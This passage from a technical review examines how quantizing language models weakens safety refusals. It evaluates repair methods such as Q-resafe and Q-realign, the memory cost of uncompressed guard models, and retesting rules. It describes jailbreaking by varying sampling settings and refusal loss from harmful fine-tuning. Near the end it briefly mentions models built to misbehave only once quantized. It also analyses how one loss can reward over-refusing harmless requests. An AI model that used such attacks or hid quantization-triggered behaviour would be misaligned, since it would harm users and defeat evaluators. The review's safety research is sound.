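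Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, ran a similar experiment with more believable results. They scored each weight by its size times its gradient, kept the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits, and rounded the others to 4. They then attacked the models by trying different sampling settings until a harmful request succeeded. Averaged over the six settings they report, the success rates were:

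| | Original | AWQ, 4 bits | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.6% | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 9.7% | 15.9% | 10.3% |

Here protection returned both models almost exactly to the original's level. But the paper's default share is again 60%, so the result doesn't show that the loss was local. The loss may not have come from rounding either, since plain AWQ still raised Llama's rate to 34.6% at 8 bits, where rounding errors are far smaller. A difference in software or prompt format could cause a loss that depends so little on precision.

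### Training the build to refuse again

The main method in *Q-resafe* trains a quantized model instead of leaving weights unquantized. It works in four steps:

1. Send the same prompts to the original and the build, and label the original's reply as the better one.
2. Score the build's weights as before and select the top 60%. Repeat the scoring every 1,000 training steps, because the important weights change.
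3. Train the selected weights with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.
4. Round the changes to the build's own format, so that the build stays small.

The prompts in the main test were ordinary conversations. Chen and colleagues applied the method to a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B and varied how many weights the method could change. The original model complied with 0.3% of the harmful requests.

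| Share of weights trained | Harmful requests that succeeded | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Training the top 20% of weights gave about 70% of the full improvement. This suggests that the improvement is somewhat concentrated in those weights, though a fifth of this model is more than a billion weights. The result also doesn't reliably show where compression did damage, because training can build refusal into weights that compression left intact. Training a random 20% would be the natural comparison.

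Most of the benefit seems to come from the preference training rather than from selecting weights. On a model made with QLoRA, ordinary DPO lowered the success rate to 2.4%, while training on the same kind of data without the preference comparison left it at 26.9%. Selecting weights saved time, as Q-resafe reached 2.4% in 1.2 GPU hours, compared with 3.8 for DPO.

The paper overstates some of the starting losses. Its main results compare a 42.4% rate for Llama under 4-bit AWQ with a 0.3% baseline, but only the AWQ figure comes from the sampling attack. The original model's rate under the same attack and setting was 25.1%.

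Q-resafe also trains the compressed model to match the original more than to be safe. It always treats the original's reply as better, even if the original answers a harmful request that the compressed model refuses. A developer who starts from an original with weak safety would restore its weaknesses along with its refusals.

### Adding alignment to the quantization objective

Methods such as GPTQ are designed to reproduce the original model's outputs on sample text. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that this goal is incomplete because it gives no special weight to what safety training changed. They work with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations, a harsher setting than 4-bit weights alone. They build on OSTQuant, which rotates and rescales a model's internal values before rounding. These transformations cancel out at full precision,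 but they affect which values the rounding distorts.

OSTQuant learns its transformations by matching the build's token probabilities to the chat model's. Wee and colleagues add a second term that involves the base model, the version from before chat and safety training:

L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_build) − α · KL(p_base ‖ p_build).

KL is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Minimizing the loss pulls the build towards the chat model through the first term and pushes it away from the base model through the second. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second covers the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most, and α is 0.75. The sample text is 128 passages from Wikipedia, so the method needs no harmful requests.

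An invented example shows a weakness in this loss. Suppose a reply can open only with a refusal or with compliance. The chat model gives the refusal a probability of 90%, and the base model gives it 20%.

| Build's probability of refusing | Pull term | Push term, before multiplying by α | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.83 | −0.59 |
| 90%, as in the chat model | 0.00 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| 95% | 0.02 | 1.91 | −1.41 |
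| 99% | 0.14 | 3.19 | −2.24 |

The build that refuses more than the chat model does has a lower loss than the faithful copy. This holds for the 99% build even when the loss uses every token and α is 1, the case in which an appendix to the paper argues that an exact copy is optimal. In practice, the transformations can change the build only a limited amount, but minimizing the loss can still exaggerate whatever chat training added, which may include a tendency to refuse harmless requests.

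The safety results come mainly from SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test:

| SafetyBench accuracy | Chat model, 16 bits | OSTQuant | With the contrastive term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

The extra term recovered about half of Llama 3.1's loss and a tenth of Qwen2's. Optimising Llama 2 7B took about 26 minutes on one GPU instead of 22, and the finished build runs no slower. Wee and colleagues compared values of α and the number of tokens by their SafetyBench scores on Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the largest gain, so that gain is probably somewhat inflated. SafetyBench is also a weak measure of refusal, as Kharinaev and colleagues showed with a control that had the refusal direction removed. Wee and colleagues tested refusal of harmful requests on only one model, Qwen2 7B, where their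 build resisted best.

These results don't support the idea that quantization selectively damaged safety. With the original OSTQuant objective, Llama 3.1 lost 5.1 points on SafetyBench and 5.5 on MMLU, the general knowledge test. The worst builds also didn't return to the base model's behaviour, contrary to the late-changes hypothesis. The base model scored 50.3% on SafetyBench, while the build made by plain rounding scored 37.5% and could hardly predict text.

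### Repairing fine-tuning while quantizing

The fourth method uses quantization to repair damage from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task can weaken its refusals, especially if the training data includes harmful examples. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) restores the refusals during the quantization that many developers would carry out anyway.

They first train a linear probe at each layer of the original chat model, using 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. They then quantize the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, learning how to rescale its values and where to clip its weights. For harmless prompts, the goal is the usual one of reproducing the layer's output. For harmful prompts, the goal is to make the loss

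log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

small, where h is the quantized layer's activations and w and b come from the probe. This loss is 2.13 when the probe's score is −2 and 0.13 when it is +2, so minimising it moves harmful prompts to the side of the boundary where the original model had them. The procedure uses 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

The table shows results for models fine-tuned on data that was 10% harmful. The quantized builds use 8 bits for both weights and activations.

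| | Harmful replies, fine-tuned | Harmful replies, Q-realign | MMLU, fine-tuned | MMLU, Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |

With the best competing defence, between 9.8% and 15.0% of replies were still harmful. Q-realign took 1.4 GPU hours and 7 GB of GPU memory for a 7B model. With 4-bit weights and activations, the share of harmful replies fell further, to 2.9%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Tan and colleagues rightly dismiss that safety score as meaningless, since a model that can't write coherent text gives few harmful answers.

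These results show that the choice of quantization settings can change refusal a great deal, even at 8 bits. They do not show that quantization damages refusal or where such damage would be. In Kaya's experiment, ordinary 8-bit rounding, which was not designed to change refusal, hardly shifted average refusal.

### Over-refusal and unfamiliar prompts

A protective method can raise refusal rates by making a model refuse more prompts of every kind, or it can work only on prompts that resemble its tuning data. The four methods were tested as follows.

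| Method | Tuned on | Tested for harmful replies or safety knowledge | Tested for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Weight Protection | AdvBench, bias questions, ordinary text | MultiJail, HEx-PHI, Do-Not-Answer, SafetyBench | AlpacaEval |
| Q-resafe | Ordinary chats; in some tests, examples built from AdvBench | AdvBench | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
| Contrastive loss | Wikipedia | SafetyBench; AdvBench for one model | Knowledge and reasoning tests |
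| Q-realign | BeaverTails harmful prompts, harmless prompts | AdvBench | MMLU, film reviews, school mathematics |

None of them tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench would reveal a model that refuses ordinary requests, but neither focuses on harmless requests with alarming wording. This gap is most serious for Critical Weight Protection, whose compressed models often appeared safer than the originals, and for the contrastive loss, which rewards overshooting.

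Critical Weight Protection has the best evidence on unfamiliar prompts. Its safety score came from English requests, but its builds also improved on other test sets and in two other languages, subject to the doubts about Llama. The contrastive loss used no harmful prompts, so it can't have been fitted to the wording of its tests. Q-realign was developed on one collection of harmful requests and tested on another, but neither consists of disguised requests. Karne found that models and monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so a method that relies on probes trained on plain requests may restore refusal mainly where the danger is obvious. Q-resafe's sampling attack changes how the model chooses its words, so it doesn't test different phrasings of a request.

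### What it costs to leave a guard uncompressed

A separate guard model can stay at 16 bits. For example, an 80 GB GPU can hold a chat model with 70 billion weights at 4.5 bits per weight, including scales, and a guard with 8 billion weights at 16 bits. The remaining memory holds the key-value cache, which for Llama 3.1 70B takes about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits.

| | Guard at 16 bits | Guard at 4.5 bits |
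|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 39.4 GB | 39.4 GB |
| Guard | 16.0 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Left for the cache | 24.6 GB | 36.1 GB |
| Tokens of conversation that fit | about 75,000 | about 110,000 |

Exempting the guard from compression takes an extra 11.5 GB of memory, so the server can handle nine 8,000-token conversations at a time instead of thirteen. These figures exclude the guard's own cache and other overhead, but a developer can make this kind of estimate before deciding whether to exempt the guard. An 8-bit guard would free most of that extra memory, since it takes about 8.5 GB.

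On a phone, leaving a guard model uncompressed can make it too large to run alongside the chat model. A chat model with 3 billion weights takes about 1.7 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, and Llama Guard 3 1B takes about 3 GB uncompressed. A phone with 4 GB of free memory can't hold both, but it can hold the chat model and Meta's 440 MB compressed guard.

An activation probe is too small to be worth compressing, but leaving it uncompressed does not protect it from changes in the chat model whose activations it reads. The developer still has to check the probe's threshold on activations from the compressed model, and perhaps retrain the probe on them.

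A chat model's refusal behavior depends on its weights and cache, so a developer can't leave it out of compression as they could a separate file. In the experiments on weights, fully restoring refusal required protecting or training more than half of them. Exempting refusal therefore means using more bits throughout, except in models like Qwen, where a small part of the cache causes most of the loss.

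### Exempt, retest or train at low precision

The best reason to exempt a guard is that ordinary tests miss its most important errors, which are rare. In the earlier example, detecting five extra misses per 100 harmful requests took a test set of about 280 requests. To check ten hazards separately, a developer would need about 2,800 reliably labeled requests and would have to test every new build on them. An uncompressed guard doesn't need this retesting on users' requests. For a large service, 11.5 GB of memory may well cost less than the testing, or than the harm from a loss the testing misses.

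But exempting a particular guard from compression may not be the best use of the memory. The 16 GB in the example could hold a guard with 28 billion weights at 4.5 bits each. Red Hat AI's 4-bit build of Llama Guard 4 lost less than a point of average recall, whereas Karne's monitors differed from one another by tens of points on the requests that the chat model answered. A rule against compression could therefore lead a developer to choose a smaller and weaker guard. A compressed guard can also match or beat its predecessor, as Meta reported for its phone guard in English. The sensible comparison is between the best guards that fit in the available memory, tested on the same rare hazards.

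Retesting works for guards and chat models alike and allows any compression method that passes, but each result applies to only one build. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) illustrates why an accuracy check cannot replace retesting. Of five models, Qwen2.5 7B lost the least of its score on medical exam questions at 4 bits (1.7%), but it still refused substantially fewer harmful medical requests. The original 16-bit models had refusal rates from 10.2% to 74.9%, a wider gap than quantization caused in any model, so choosing a good original comes first.

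A developer whose build fails can make another with different calibration text and test again. This is reasonable, since Kaya found that shifts depend on the particular rounding error. But after ten attempts, the best score will partly reflect luck, so the developer has to confirm it on new prompts. The protocol from the controlled experiments sets some prompts aside for this.

Training at low precision avoids much of the mismatch. If a developer trains the model at 4 bits from the start, or at least does the safety training at 4 bits, there is no separate original whose test results users might wrongly apply to the build. The available evidence covers only a weaker version, LLM-QAT, which takes a finished chat model and trains it further while simulating the rounding. Chen and colleagues found that after such training on harmless conversations, the 4-bit Llama 2 7B complied with 16.9% of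 harmful requests, compared with 0.3% for the original. Further preference training lowered the rate to 1.5%. So adapting the weights to low precision doesn't preserve refusal by itself, and safety training should come after or alongside it.

Low-precision training has other drawbacks. Adding the preference training to LLM-QAT took 9.6 GPU hours for a 7B model, which is manageable, but a developer who supports several formats would have to repeat the work for each. The training text is also a risk. When Chen and colleagues used ten harmful examples, the LLM-QAT build complied with 71.2% of harmful requests. Most of this came from the examples, because the 16-bit model reached 50.0% after training on the same number. The behaviour of a model trained with 4-bit weights can still change if an operator compresses its cache or runs it in different software, so it needs testing too.

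Exempting a guard from compression is a good default on a server when its estimated memory use is as small as in the example. On a small device, a compressed guard that passes tests for each hazard is better than none. A system can also use both, with the compressed guard sending close decisions to an uncompressed one elsewhere. For chat models, retesting is the only one of the three rules that a developer can apply to models already in use.

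### Testing the build that people use

Someone can also design a model to behave well at full precision and misbehave only after it is quantized, so the released version needs its own test even when the original performs very well.

In August 2026, Ferrara proposed that evaluation rules take this into account. He points to the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples of regimes that increasingly turn on evaluations, and argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version on which someone ran it. He makes three requests:

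- Evaluations should record the precision and configuration of the model they tested, and name the configuration that users receive.
- Developers should test quantized builds again, including for bias.
- The tests should include long, open-ended answers in more than one language.

The first request takes little effort and follows directly from the evidence. A certificate for a 16-bit model shows little about a build that someone made later with unknown calibration text. The label "4-bit" would be too vague to identify that build. Ferrara reports that precision labels understated the compression of the builds he examined by a factor of 3 to 14. The label also omits the cache precision and the software, which caused large losses in tests by Xu and colleagues and by Kübler and colleagues. A useful record would therefore identify the exact file, quantization method, calibration text, cache precision,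 software and chat template. If the system includes a guard or probe, the record would also give its version and threshold.

The evidence for the third request is more mixed. Ferrara found stereotypes in 24 to 27% of open-ended answers, in all eight languages he tested, even though the models kept passing the standard checks on refusal and multiple-choice bias. That is a good reason to test open-ended answers. But the rate varied little across compression levels, which suggests that much of the stereotyping was there regardless of precision, and Ferrara says that the effect of heavier compression depends on which judge scores the answers.

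He also gives a reason for rules to require tests instead of particular remedies. Letting a model reason before answering roughly halved the stereotypes in some model families and had no effect in others. The protective methods also vary by model. The contrastive loss recovered half of what one model had lost and a tenth of what another had. A law requiring one of these methods would leave some models unprotected while appearing to solve the problem.

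A rule of this kind must also specify who does the testing. The company that offers a build to users is in the best position to test it, since it knows the software, the cache settings and the guard. The original developer may never see the builds that third parties make, but it could make testing much easier by publishing the test prompts and the original model's replies, so that anyone who makes a build can count the decisions that changed.
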